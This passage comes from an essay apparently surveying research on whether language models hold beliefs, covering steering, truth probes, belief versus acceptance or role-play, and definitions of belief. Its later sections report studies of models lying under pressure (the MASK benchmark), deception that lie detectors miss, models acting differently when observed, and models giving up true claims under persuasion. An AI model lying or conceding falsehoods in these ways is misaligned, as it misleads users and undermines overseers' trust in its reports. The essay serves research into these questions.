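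They tested this mainly by getting a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to adopt unpleasant personas, such as a psychopath. The prompt contained up to 128 questions asking whether the model would say a certain statement, each with the answer the persona would give, followed by a new question. Half the persona's answers were "Yes" and half "No", so steering couldn't succeed just by making one word more likely. Their equation for the log odds that the model answers as the persona would is

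log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α),

where m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples and b is the log of the prior odds. The numbers a and γ say how much steering and examples count, and α makes each new example count for less than the one before.

Suppose that a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that N examples add √N to the log odds. Without steering, the log odds reach zero at 16 examples, because √16 = 4, and with more examples the model is more likely than not to answer as the persona. Steering with a strength of 2 lowers the number needed to 4, and a strength of −2 raises it to 36.

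Bigelow and colleagues estimated the equation's four parameters from the model's behaviour at some steering strengths, then used them to predict its behaviour at others. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 over five personas. The correlation between the predicted and actual number of examples at which the model switched to the persona was 0.97.

It is less clear what this fit shows about belief. The equation treats the probability of a persona-like answer as the model's degree of belief in the persona, so a good fit can't test whether the answers express a belief. The steering term also doesn't have to be interpreted as a prior, because a single piece of strong evidence received before any examples would add the same constant. The fit is evidence against the idea that steering works like extra examples. In the numerical case above, a steering strength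 of 2 has the same effect as 4 examples when there are no others. Adding 4 examples to an existing 16 would raise the log odds by only √20 − √16, or about 0.47, whereas steering would still raise them by 2.

The equation also applies only within limits. Steering usually worked at only one layer or a few, became unpredictable when it was too strong, and had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini. The equation also describes averages over many prompts better than single answers.

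The account suggests a test for truth directions that doesn't depend on the word "belief". If pushing the claim "fruta means goat" towards true is like changing a prior, then text that uses "fruta" to mean "fruit" should gradually cancel the effect, and a stronger push should take more text to cancel. We expect beliefs to respond to evidence this way. If the model kept calling the claim true whatever text it was given, the intervention would be acting on its answer directly.

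### Beliefs that follow a curve

All of these interventions move activations in a straight line. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found a case where this changes more than it should. They gave a 1-billion-parameter Llama model a long list of numbers drawn at random from a bell curve and studied its predictions for the next number. After about 100 numbers, the predictions had roughly the right average and spread. The model's "belief" here is its estimate of the curve that produced the list.

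As the average varied from 300 to 700 with the spread fixed at 100, the activations traced a curved path. Steering halfway along the straight line from 300 to 700 brought the predicted average to about 500, but it also made the predictions much more spread out. Steering along the curve moved the average and largely preserved the spread. A circle shows why the straight path increases the spread. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both at distance 1 from the centre, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), is only 0.71 away from it. If distance from the centre represented the model's certainty, a straight line between two equally certain states would pass through less certain ones.

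Sarfati and colleagues also tracked the activations as the evidence changed. The list averaged 300 for the first 1,000 numbers and 700 after that. The model's estimate of the average adjusted quickly, but its predictions became more spread out at first and took about 300 tokens to narrow again, as we might expect from someone who has just learned that an old assumption no longer holds.

An independent replication in 2026 reproduced the curved paths, the response to the switch and the advantage of steering along the curve, but not one set of published magnitudes. Sarfati and colleagues had trained a separate probe direction for each average and reported that they could closely estimate the direction for 350, for example, from those for 300 and 400. In the replication, the estimated and trained directions were much less similar, even with the original study's code. The claim that neighbouring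 directions form an orderly family still holds, but the reported closeness of the match should be treated with caution until someone explains the discrepancy. The steering result doesn't depend on that match, because the curve that worked best came from the average activations, not the probes.

Paths of this kind also appear in ordinary text. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked a model after each sentence of a story how happy, sad or frightening the story was. They plotted these ratings as a path through a space of emotions, and the activations from the same points in the story as another path. The distances between emotions in the two spaces had a correlation of 0.92, and the correlation for genres was 0.89. Steering towards happiness shifted the path towards the happy part of the space. The researchers recorded the activations without showing the model the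 questions, so the model was tracking the story's mood without being asked to.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to claims that are simply true or false. "Paris is in France" is either true or false, but a model's confidence in it could vary continuously, as estimates of an average do. If the model represents confidence along a curve, steering in a straight line from true towards false could also disturb other things it represents. In that case, a researcher who found that steering made the model's answers erratic could not conclude either that the model doesn't use the direction or that its belief had changed.

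### Evidence that would be strong enough

The most convincing evidence of use would come from one intervention that changed a model's behaviour in several unrelated tasks, in ways the researcher had predicted. For example, she could write down how she expects the model's behaviour in each task to change, then use steering or training to lower its confidence that umbrellas keep people dry.

| Task | Before the intervention | After it |
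|---|---|---|
| Advise someone who wants to stay dry and has an umbrella and a newspaper | Take the umbrella | Take the newspaper |
| Advise an actor who wants to be soaked by the rain before a scene | Leave the umbrella at home | The umbrella makes no difference |
| Explain why one of two people caught in a shower is dry | Perhaps she had an umbrella | Perhaps she found a doorway |
| Estimate umbrella sales in a rainy city | High | Low |
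| Say whether a raincoat keeps people dry | Yes | Yes |
| Translate "umbrella" into French | "Parapluie" | "Parapluie" |

The actor is there because beliefs produce different actions when combined with different goals. If the intervention had only made the model dislike the word "umbrella", the model would still tell her to leave the umbrella at home. The answers about the raincoat and the translation should stay the same. If they changed, the intervention would have affected much more than one belief. A meaningless disturbance with an even chance of changing each of the first four answers as predicted would get all four right only one time in 16, and further tasks would make this even less likely.

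The researcher also has to fix the details of the intervention in advance. *ChainSearch* (2026), a study of whether models represent the correctness of their own reasoning, defines each candidate direction by the kind of correctness it should track, the text position and part of the network it comes from, and the method used to find it. It then tests separately whether correctness can be read from the direction and whether steering along it improves the reasoning. With so many combinations available, someone who chose a new direction and strength for every task could probably produce most of the predicted answers even if the model had no corresponding belief.

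She should also try the intervention in both directions and compare it with others of the same size. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) gives working definitions that she could adapt. A set of features is sufficient if activating it improves performance, necessary if suppressing it makes performance worse, and specific if matched random features don't have the same effect. In the umbrella example, the direction would meet all three definitions if raising the score made a model that doubted umbrellas recommend them, lowering it stopped an ordinary model from recommending them, and random vectors of the same length did neither. The direction from likely and unlikely text would be a better comparison than a random one, because it changed verdicts in Marks and Tegmark's experiments without classifying truth reliably.

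Some of the tasks should include an argument against the planted claim. The prompted models that Slocum and colleagues tested would have passed tasks without one, but they easily gave up the claim in debate, which suggests that they had been going along with the prompt.

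## Belief told apart from acceptance, supposition and playing a part

Going along with a claim can look much like believing it. Suppose a defence lawyer is too cynical to believe her clients, but treats each one's innocence as settled until the trial ends. She looks for other suspects and keeps her questions to witnesses consistent with her client's story. If most of her clients are innocent, the claims that guide her work are mostly accurate. They are also coherent, and she uses them uniformly across different kinds of case, but she doesn't believe them.

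### Accepting, supposing and speaking in a role

Philosophers call the lawyer's attitude acceptance, which they usually describe as taking a claim as a premise in practical deliberation and action. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argued that attitudes other than belief also guide practical reasoning. Practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another where it also matters. The lawyer accepts her client's innocence in court, but not when she decides whether to lend him her car. In court, she may also leave out things she believes, such as a confession that the judge has excluded. Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, considers cases in which people seem to have moral reasons to believe something against the evidence, and proposes that these cases concern acceptance rather than belief.

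Bratman distinguished acceptance from supposition and pretence. A mathematician who supposes that the square root of 2 is a fraction, to derive a contradiction, reasons from the claim but bases no practical decision on it. An actor who says on stage that the Earth stands still may not even reason from it. Language models do all three on request. They plan within a budget the user has told them to assume, work out what would follow if the Moon vanished, and write lines for a flat-earther.

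Two tests help to separate belief from acceptance. A belief changes with the evidence, and it stays the same when only the practical stakes change. A lawyer who privately believes her client is guilty would change her mind if he had a good alibi, but not because he faced life in prison rather than a small fine. Her acceptance of his innocence in court depends on her job, and new evidence against him won't end it while she is defending him.

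Higher stakes can still change what a believer does without changing her degree of belief. Someone who is 95% sure that a train leaves at noon may rely on this for a day out but check the timetable before a job interview. So a change in behaviour is evidence of a change in attitude only if a fixed degree of belief wouldn't explain it.

### Friedman and Duede's objection to probes

Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are too coarse to tell belief from acceptance. Accepted claims also influence what a model predicts, can occur across subjects and have to be somewhat coherent. A state could therefore meet Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for belief and still be an acceptance. A probe's training labels are the same whichever attitude the model takes. Friedman and Duede say that designing a dataset that separates the two attitudes is a research task.

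They propose starting with behaviour across many settings. They argue that the relevant environment for a language model is a conversation, broadly understood. Researchers can vary the model's training and standing instructions, the kinds of prompt, the tools available and how much earlier text the model can read, then record what it writes and which tools it calls.

The proposal follows a 2017 argument about neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues. Weakly electric fish adjust their electric fields to avoid jamming one another, and scientists had studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. When the scientists watched fish hunting, they realised such broad signals mostly came from communication, while prey produced narrow ones. They then applied narrow signals and found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

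Friedman and Duede are right about probes trained and tested on lists of plain sentences. But the fish researchers went back to studying mechanisms once they had learned from behaviour which signals to use, and researchers can do the same with probes. Behaviour can also be ambiguous, since a good lawyer acts in court just as a believer would. Friedman and Duede themselves note that models' reports about their own behaviour are often misleading, and that models may act differently when they detect an observer.

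### Varying stakes and evidence separately

A probing experiment could vary stakes and evidence separately. Suppose a model is planning a dinner, and the researcher is testing the claim "The cake contains no nuts". Every prompt includes a friend's recollection that the cake has no nuts, and some add a printed label that agrees. The guest either dislikes nuts or is severely allergic to them. The researcher ends each prompt with the claim and records its score on a probe she has already fitted to ordinary facts. In separate runs, she leaves out the claim and asks the model to choose the menu.

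Suppose the recollection alone supports a credence of 0.95 that the cake is nut-free, and the label raises it to 0.9995. Serving a nut-free cake is worth 1 point. Serving nuts costs 5 points if the guest dislikes them and 1,000 if she is allergic. With only the recollection, serving the cake has an expected value of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.70 for the guest who dislikes nuts and 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −49.05 for the allergic guest. With the label, the value for the allergic guest rises to about 0.50.

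| Evidence | Guest | Serve the cake? | Score if it tracks belief | Score if it tracks acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recollection | Dislikes nuts | Yes | Fairly high | High |
| Recollection | Allergic | No | Fairly high | Low |
| Recollection and label | Dislikes nuts | Yes | Very high | High |
| Recollection and label | Allergic | Yes | Very high | High |

The researcher could use the scores to separate the two attitudes. The menus alone wouldn't be enough, because a believer and someone who merely accepts the claim when it is safe to do so would choose the same four menus. If the direction tracks belief, learning about the allergy should change the menu but not the score. The researcher could test for supposition by telling the model to assume that the cake contains no nuts. The menu should then follow the instruction, while the score should still follow the evidence.

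The experiment would need several controls. A host expecting an allergic guest has probably checked the ingredients, so the prompt has to rule this out. Otherwise the allergy itself would be evidence about the ingredients. Mentioning danger might lower the score of every sentence, so the researcher should also score unrelated claims. Because irrelevant text can move a probe's output about as much as a relevant premise does, she should compare the label with other text of the same length.

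A successful experiment would refute the claim that probes can't make the distinction. It would also support part of Friedman and Duede's case, because the researcher would have to consider how believers behave before choosing these settings.

### Directions that change with the role

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied a model's role without giving it new evidence about the facts. They gave a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model yes-or-no questions, each paired with either possible answer, and fitted a "factuality" direction to the activations at the answer. They then told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers. After this, factual answers scored lower on the direction than false ones.

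The direction might have tracked which answer was appropriate, so Lampinen and colleagues fitted a new one using opposite-day prompts as well as plain ones. The new direction still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the text presented the model as describing the spiritual power of chakras and finally calling itself a god. Scores for questions about chakras reversed, while scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same. The accuracy of the model's own answers to the chakra questions also fell, from 77.8% to zero, but the model still got 95% of the general questions right.

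A conversation like this contains no good evidence for chakras, so the change in scores doesn't look like a reasonable change of belief. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the scores moved back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Replaying a conversation written by another model had much the same effect as a conversation with the model itself. Science-fiction stories, which were openly fictional, changed the scores much less. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model was playing a role and that its knowledge or "beliefs" had not fundamentally changed.

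That reading is plausible, but it means the direction does not measure what the model believes independently of its role. They tested only a few conversations, and other directions may change less with the role. For example, von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe that still separated true from false answers when the model played a flat-earther.

### Whose belief a direction represents

Models may also represent what other people believe, as Farquhar and colleagues expected. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used short stories about people's beliefs. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. A colleague swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. Each story ended with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". The researchers trained one set of probes to predict whether Noor would think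 the statement true, and another to predict whether an all-knowing observer would.

They probed the outputs of individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer, in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The probes could predict the observer's view from many heads. For most heads, they predicted Noor's view no better than chance, but for a group in the middle layers their accuracy was over 80%. Steering the model towards "Noor believes it, but it is false" raised its accuracy on questions about mistaken characters from 33% to 66%, while steering with random vectors left it at 33%. The same steering towards false belief lowered accuracy on questions about characters who were not mistaken from 95% to 85%.

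Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, ran control tests on 12 models. When they shuffled the labels at random, the probes' accuracy fell to chance, so the probes could not simply fit any labelling. The probes also kept most of their accuracy when the researchers reduced the activations to a few main dimensions. But irrelevant changes to the prompt, such as adding ten random tokens, could make a character's beliefs harder to decode.

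Even with these controls, the probes may detect something other than belief. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports attention heads that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same pattern appeared when the outdated representation was a photograph, which has no beliefs. The paper leaves open whether models also have mechanisms specific to belief.

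The observer's view may not be the model's own belief either, although Zhu and colleagues treat it that way. It is what is true in the story, and a model can follow a story without believing that Noor exists. The two would differ in a story where a treaty has given Paris to Japan but Noor hasn't heard about it. Noor thinks Paris is in France, in the story it is in Japan, and the model presumably still takes the real Paris to be in France. With several such stories, including some where Noor's view also differs from the real facts, researchers could test which of the three a direction follows, which a single high score doesn't show.

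### What a model says under pressure

Defining lying is another way to separate belief from what a speaker says in a role. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing pressures it to deceive, if it also answers related questions consistently. The model lies if it then makes a statement that contradicts this belief and intends someone to accept that statement. A model that reports a mistaken belief is inaccurate but is not lying.

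The benchmark contains 1,500 examples. One claim concerns whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The researchers give the model a prompt that creates a reason to lie, and separately ask it about the claim three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no claims they add two indirect questions. Another language model extracts a definite answer from each reply, if there is one. If the neutral answers conflict, the researchers record that the model has no belief about the claim and don't count its statement as a lie.

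The ten models in Ren and colleagues' main table lied in 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63.0% (Grok 2) of cases. Models trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs (correlation 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). Their neutral answers were also consistent more often. To check the benchmark's labels, the researchers took GPT-4o out of its assigned persona and asked whether it had lied. Its answers agreed with the labels in 83.6% of cases.

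Newer results vary widely, so the original rates are a poor guide to current models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives a score of 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and around 45% for most others. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's share of honest answers from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. GPT-5 also scored high when *Lies We Can See* (2026) reran the public test.

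The scores can also miss deception, because each example tests only one claim. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes an answer about rodents at a church. The model did not lie about whether staff knew about them, so the benchmark did not count the answer as deceptive, but it invented other reassuring details, such as that the church was working with pest control. Missed deception matters more when testing lie detectors on single answers than when comparing models.

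Asking neutral questions is a sensible way to test for belief, like asking the lawyer what she thinks after work. But it is less clear when a chatbot is out of role, because developers train it to answer plain questions as a helpful assistant, which may also be a role. Five consistent answers could come from a belief or from a well-learned role, and the follow-up question to GPT-4o has the same weakness. The benchmark does show that models give different answers in different settings, and that one of these settings puts less pressure on them to deceive.

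A probe could add to this evidence if its score for the claim still matched the model's neutral answers while the model said the opposite under pressure. Ordinary probes may not be good enough, since Ying and colleagues' probes did little better than chance when a model changed its answer to please a user.

### Stability over time and fragmented belief

All of these tests compare a model in different settings or at different times, but Herrmann and Levinstein don't require decoded states to be stable over time. They note that philosophers agree less about how beliefs should change than about how they should fit together at one moment, and that methods for measuring such change with probes are still immature. They are especially reluctant to restrict changes during training, but they think some stability within a conversation may be a reasonable requirement.

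Bayes's theorem gives one standard for how far evidence should move a credence. In the dinner example, a credence of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 that the cake has no nuts. If the label appears on 99% of nut-free cakes and 1% of the others, seeing it multiplies the odds by 99, giving 1,881 to 1, or a credence of about 0.9995. A user who only repeats that the cake has no nuts should move the credence much less.

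Herrmann and Levinstein's caution about requiring beliefs to change rationally over time makes sense for training, which often aims to change what a model believes, but it is harder to defend within a conversation. We can tell belief from acceptance only by seeing how a state responds when stakes or evidence change, so a definition whose conditions apply only at a single moment will include acceptances. A believer need not be a perfect Bayesian, but it should respond more to evidence than to repetition.

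Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, tested whether models' beliefs stayed consistent as the context grew. They wrote multiple-choice questions on which every option was correct, so that a model's problem-solving ability would not affect the result. Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did, but it also increased their logical failures.

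Behavior that changes between contexts doesn't always count against belief. Friedman and Duede take from Elga and Rayo (2021) the view that a person's beliefs can be divided into fragments, with different situations calling up different fragments. A man may write his mother's birthday correctly on a form, then agree to a business trip on the same date. He still knows when her birthday is, but planning the trip didn't bring it to mind. The edited model could be fragmented in a similar way, since it sent tourists to Rome to see the Eiffel Tower but didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome.

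Researchers could use fragmentation to explain away almost any inconsistency if they could invent a new fragment for each answer. They should therefore be able to predict which cues will call up which fragment, and each fragment should respond to evidence. If the man sees his mother's birthday on a calendar while planning the trip, he will probably change the date. Someone who had only accepted a date for planning purposes might see the same calendar and keep the date.

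### Whether models have core beliefs

Some beliefs should be especially hard to dislodge because many others depend on them. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, distinguish this centrality from certainty. A person may be equally sure that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Madrid is the capital of Spain, but giving up the arithmetic would disrupt far more of what she thinks. The researchers tried to talk models out of both claims, and out of the claims that the Earth is round, that evolution is true and that the Moon landings happened.

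They pressured the models by appealing to friendship and trust, arguing that a model only repeats its training data, exploiting its earlier concessions, and criticising its style of arguing. None of this was evidence against the claims. A model "capitulated" if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement.

All eight models available in October 2025 gave way, typically within three to eight turns. The eight tested in February 2026, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, often resisted appeals to friendship but eventually gave way to arguments about whether they could know anything. None of the models kept the original claim while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the five claims did not function as core beliefs under these conditions, but they do not conclude that models have no core beliefs.

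Even this limited conclusion depends on a strict criterion. The researchers ran each test five times and counted the model as giving way if it did so in any run. A model with a 10% chance of giving way in each independent run would fail 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). They don't report how often each model gave way, or how often it suspended judgement instead of endorsing the falsehood. They also didn't test people, who may suspend judgement about the whole external world in a philosophy seminar and still act afterwards as though it exists.

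The models may also have been pretending to agree. Sokol and colleagues excluded openly hypothetical answers and told the models not to pretend, but they acknowledge that they could not rule out pretence that the models didn't signal. For example, after GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat, it described the sun as a lamp circling across a ceiling, which could have been either a consequence it drew from a new belief or part of a story.

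A practical task could help to show whether a model that calls the Earth flat believes it. On the usual flat-Earth map, which has the North Pole at its centre, Sydney and Santiago are more than twice as far apart as they are on a globe. Suppose the model calls the Earth flat and then plans a flight between the two cities. If it still allowed fuel for the shorter distance, calling the Earth flat would not have changed the belief it used to plan the flight.

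## Candidate definitions tested on the same cases

Suppose a model says the Earth is flat but calculates the fuel for a journey as if it were round. Whether the model believes the Earth is flat depends on what we mean by belief. A researcher who relies on probes would check whether "The Earth is flat" scores high on a truth direction, while one who relies on behaviour would point to the fuel calculation. We can compare such definitions by stating them exactly and applying them to the same cases. Any definition must get two of these cases right, because their answers are not in doubt. Tracks in the snow don't believe anything, and people do, even though their beliefs often conflict.

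### Four definitions

- **Probe definition:** a system believes p if a truth probe, trained to separate other true claims from false ones, classifies the system's internal state for p as true.
- **Four-condition definition:** a system believes p if it has an internal state that decodes as "p is true", and states of this kind are accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used by the system as beliefs. Each condition comes in degrees.
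- **Behavioural definition:** a system believes p if we can predict what it does in a wide range of situations by treating it as a roughly rational agent that believes p, along with whatever else such an agent ought to believe given its information.
- **Stricter definition:** a system believes p if it has a state that guides its behaviour in several unrelated tasks as a belief in p would, mostly fits its other beliefs, and survives rewording. The state must also respond to evidence about p and stay the same when only the stakes change.

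The four conditions come from Herrmann and Levinstein, and the behavioural definition follows a proposal by Bryan Wilder. Nobody officially holds the stricter definition, which keeps the conditions of use and coherence and adds the two tests that separate belief from acceptance. It leaves out accuracy because a deceived believer may be wrong about nearly everything, and it leaves out uniformity because a believer could store its opinions in several formats.

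### The probe definition in use

Researchers seldom state the probe definition explicitly, but Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) come close in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* They had language models play games with hidden information, including a form of poker, and trained linear probes to predict facts such as an opponent's card from the activations just before the model acted. They call the probe's estimate the model's "internal belief" but add that it need not be a belief in the philosophical sense.

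Sobotka and colleagues had good reasons for this choice. In game theory, a belief is a probability distribution over hidden facts, which the researcher knows. They also checked that the probes weren't computing the answers themselves. They trained the same kind of classifier directly on the information in the prompt, and its accuracy at identifying the model's type of opponent stayed near chance, so the model must have done some of the inference.

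Leaving action out of the definition also made it possible to test how well the models acted on the estimates that the probes decoded. These estimates were usually more accurate than the models' own answers to direct questions. Acting optimally on them would have raised the models' payoffs in about 95% of games, and steering them changed the models' actions only weakly. If a belief had to guide action by definition, nobody could call this a gap between belief and action. But the word "estimate" would have described the same finding without suggesting that the models relied on what the probes decoded.

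### How far the four conditions depend on usefulness

Herrmann and Levinstein openly wanted their conditions to be useful to researchers, and this aim affected some conditions more than others. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, and they chose truth over reasonableness partly for its usefulness. They base the use condition on the ordinary idea that beliefs guide action, and they include coherence partly because a model's beliefs should help explain its success.

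They had a practical reason for looking inside the model. In 2024 they thought models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs, because models did not plan far ahead and could not collect winnings from a bet. Agents that work for hours now give an observer far more behaviour to interpret.

Adding usefulness as a requirement raises the standard for belief, because a state must then be convenient to study as well as play the role of belief. The requirement therefore doesn't add to the problem with loose definitions, which was that "believes" leads readers to draw conclusions the evidence doesn't support. It may, however, wrongly rule out real beliefs that are hard to decode.

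A more serious problem is that the requirements can be met to different degrees. Suppose we rate each one from 0 to 1 and average the ratings. A direction that the model never uses might get 0.95 for accuracy, 0.9 for coherence, 0.9 for uniformity and 0 for use, an average of 0.69. A state that the model relies on heavily but that is harder to decode might get 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8, an average of 0.68. The unused direction would then count as slightly more belief-like. Herrmann and Levinstein write that a representation must satisfy all four requirements, so the better reading is that a state that the model never uses fails, however well it does on the other three.

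The uniformity condition raises a different problem, because whether a model meets it can depend on the available methods. Herrmann and Levinstein expect that researchers with better techniques may find a uniform scheme where simple probes have failed, for example by learning which layer to read for each type of sentence. An unchanged model could then start to meet the condition because someone had invented a better decoder, whereas a person does not gain a belief when a scientist builds a better scanner. Herrmann and Levinstein partly accept this objection, saying that a model which tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, although it would have no single belief-like representation.

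### A test of all four conditions

Most experiments test only one or two of these conditions. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the residual stream and on the outputs of individual attention heads.

Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Coherence was only moderate. Training the probes on varied data produced truth directions that were consistent across subjects, as uniformity requires. The results were especially good for single attention heads. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) had also found that probes on attention heads consistently did better than probes on whole layers.

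A head's output may be easier to decode than the residual stream because it contains less unrelated information. But a model has many heads, and some will score well by chance. If a researcher tested 1,024 heads that carried no information about truth on the same 100 sentences, the best one would probably classify about 66 sentences correctly. She would need to test the head she chose on new sentences before concluding that it carries information about truth.

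Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the results fit some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, and support the view that models can have propositional attitudes on those accounts. If a functionalist theory requires only a state that tracks truth and influences behaviour, these results are good evidence that large models have such states. Further experiments would be needed to show that models meet a theory that also requires the state to respond to evidence and combine with goals.

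Moderate coherence is the weakest part of the case, because a propositional attitude has to be an attitude to a proposition, however it is worded. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" describe the same situation. If a probe gives them 0.9 and 0.8, we can treat the difference as noise. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.4, it is probably measuring a reaction to the wording. A moderate result supports the conclusion only if it is closer to the first case.

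Steering is also limited as evidence of use. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions to emotions in language models and calls the use that steering establishes "role-neutral", meaning that steering shows that a state affects behaviour but not that it does so in the way an emotion would. The same is true of belief. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* comes closer to testing the right role, because steering along its belief direction changed whether models retracted their answers, and someone who stops believing an answer should be more willing to retract it.

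All four conditions should also hold for the same direction, since a direction can meet one and fail another. Ying and colleagues found a general direction that worked across several kinds of truth but made a model less truthful when they steered with it. A researcher who showed uniformity with one direction and use with another would not have found a state that met both conditions.

Friedman and Duede warn that a probe may have found an acceptance rather than a belief. This is a good objection to the word "beliefs" in Mendozza and Søgaard's title, but a weaker objection to their conclusion about propositional attitudes, because acceptance is also a propositional attitude. The study therefore gives some support to the claim that, on an undemanding theory, models have attitudes of some kind, and less support to the claim that those attitudes are beliefs.

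### What a rational agent ought to believe

Wilder, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, starts from behaviour. He thinks it makes sense to attribute beliefs to a system if it is coherent enough for us to predict what it will try to do from what it believes, wants and knows. Systems can vary between two extremes. At one, an agent's response to one situation reveals nothing about its response to any other, and he thinks we could not describe it as having beliefs. At the other, an agent's every choice follows from its probabilities and preferences.

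Wilder requires that we be able to predict the system by comparing it with a rational agent that believes what it ought to in the circumstances. Predictability alone isn't enough, since we can also predict a pendulum. He admits that people never fully meet this standard of rationality, but he sees no way to do without one, because strange enough beliefs and desires would fit any behaviour.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into tests in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain disease, and separately asked them to diagnose the patient or decline to. If the stated probability is the model's real belief, it should reflect all the information about the disease that the model uses to decide. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of having the disease, and diagnoses it in 40 of them.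 If 20 of those 40 have the disease but only 10 of the other 60 do, the model used information in its diagnoses that its stated probability left out.

All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed this test, but the failures were small for the strongest models. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of about 5–6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for a Llama 4 model. Only one combination clearly failed a further test of whether models moved towards actions that suit a sick patient as their stated probability rose.

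The tests assume nothing about the model's preferences except that they depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. This generality limits what passing can show. Yamin and colleagues say that passing is closer to failing to refute a reported belief than to proving it, and that a sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

Smolin and Wilder did not assume that any one answer expressed the model's belief. They asked models 16 questions about each case, including requests for a probability, practical decisions and bets. The cases came from kidney-disease screening, a game of hidden identities called Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. They inferred a single number z, the model's degree of belief, from some of its answers and used it to predict the others. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula was

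log odds of acting = α + β × log odds of z.

If α is 1.39 and β is 2, a model acts 20% of the time when its z is 0.2, half the time when its z is 1/3, and 80% of the time when its z is 0.5.

For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the most capable models, they were also accurate on subjects and types of question that Smolin and Wilder left out when fitting the formula. Weaker models were less predictable and often needed higher confidence before acting when the decision was presented as a bet. If a model applies the same high threshold to every bet, one value of z can explain both its estimate that an event is 60% likely and its refusal of a favourable bet on that event, even though the two answers look incoherent.

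This is some of the best evidence that strong models behave as if they have beliefs, but it is limited to single decisions about yes-or-no questions. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all of this evidence and still deny that the models believe anything.

### The seven cases

The Eiffel Tower agent is the only new case. A user asks an agent for a weekend trip to see the Eiffel Tower. The agent books a flight to Paris and a hotel there, although the user never mentioned the city. The table shows whether each claim in the first column holds under each definition.

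| Case and claim | Probe | Four conditions | Behavioural | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat: the room is too cold | Yes | Barely | Barely | No |
| Tracks in snow: a wolf crossed the field | Yes | No | No | No |
| Readable but unused direction: Paris is in France | Yes | No | Not because of the direction | Not because of the direction |
| Model with an implanted fact: cakes bake at 450°F | Yes | Largely | Yes | Probably, but stakes untested |
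| Systematically deceived model: Paris is in Japan | May get it backwards | No | Yes | Yes, if it responds to evidence |
| Trip-booking agent: the Eiffel Tower is in Paris | Depends on the score | Unknown from the booking | Yes, if other tasks agree | Unknown from the booking |
| Inconsistent human: a street runs east to west | Unknown | Yes, to a degree | Yes, to a degree | Yes, in most cases |

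Suppose a researcher trains a classifier to tell from photographs of snowy fields whether a wolf has crossed them. The classifier uses the physical state of the snow in the way a truth probe uses a network's activations. If being readable in this way were enough for belief, the snow in a crossed field would believe that a wolf had crossed it. Snow has no beliefs, so we should reject the probe definition.

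Restricting the probe definition to neural networks is arbitrary without a reason to treat an activation differently from a pawprint. The obvious reason is that the rest of the network can use the activation, but accepting it means replacing the probe definition with one that requires use. Without that requirement, the restricted definition would still count as beliefs directions that the network ignores.

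The other definitions exclude the snow because it doesn't use the information. The four conditions exclude it only if use is required, since the tracks in it can be extremely accurate.

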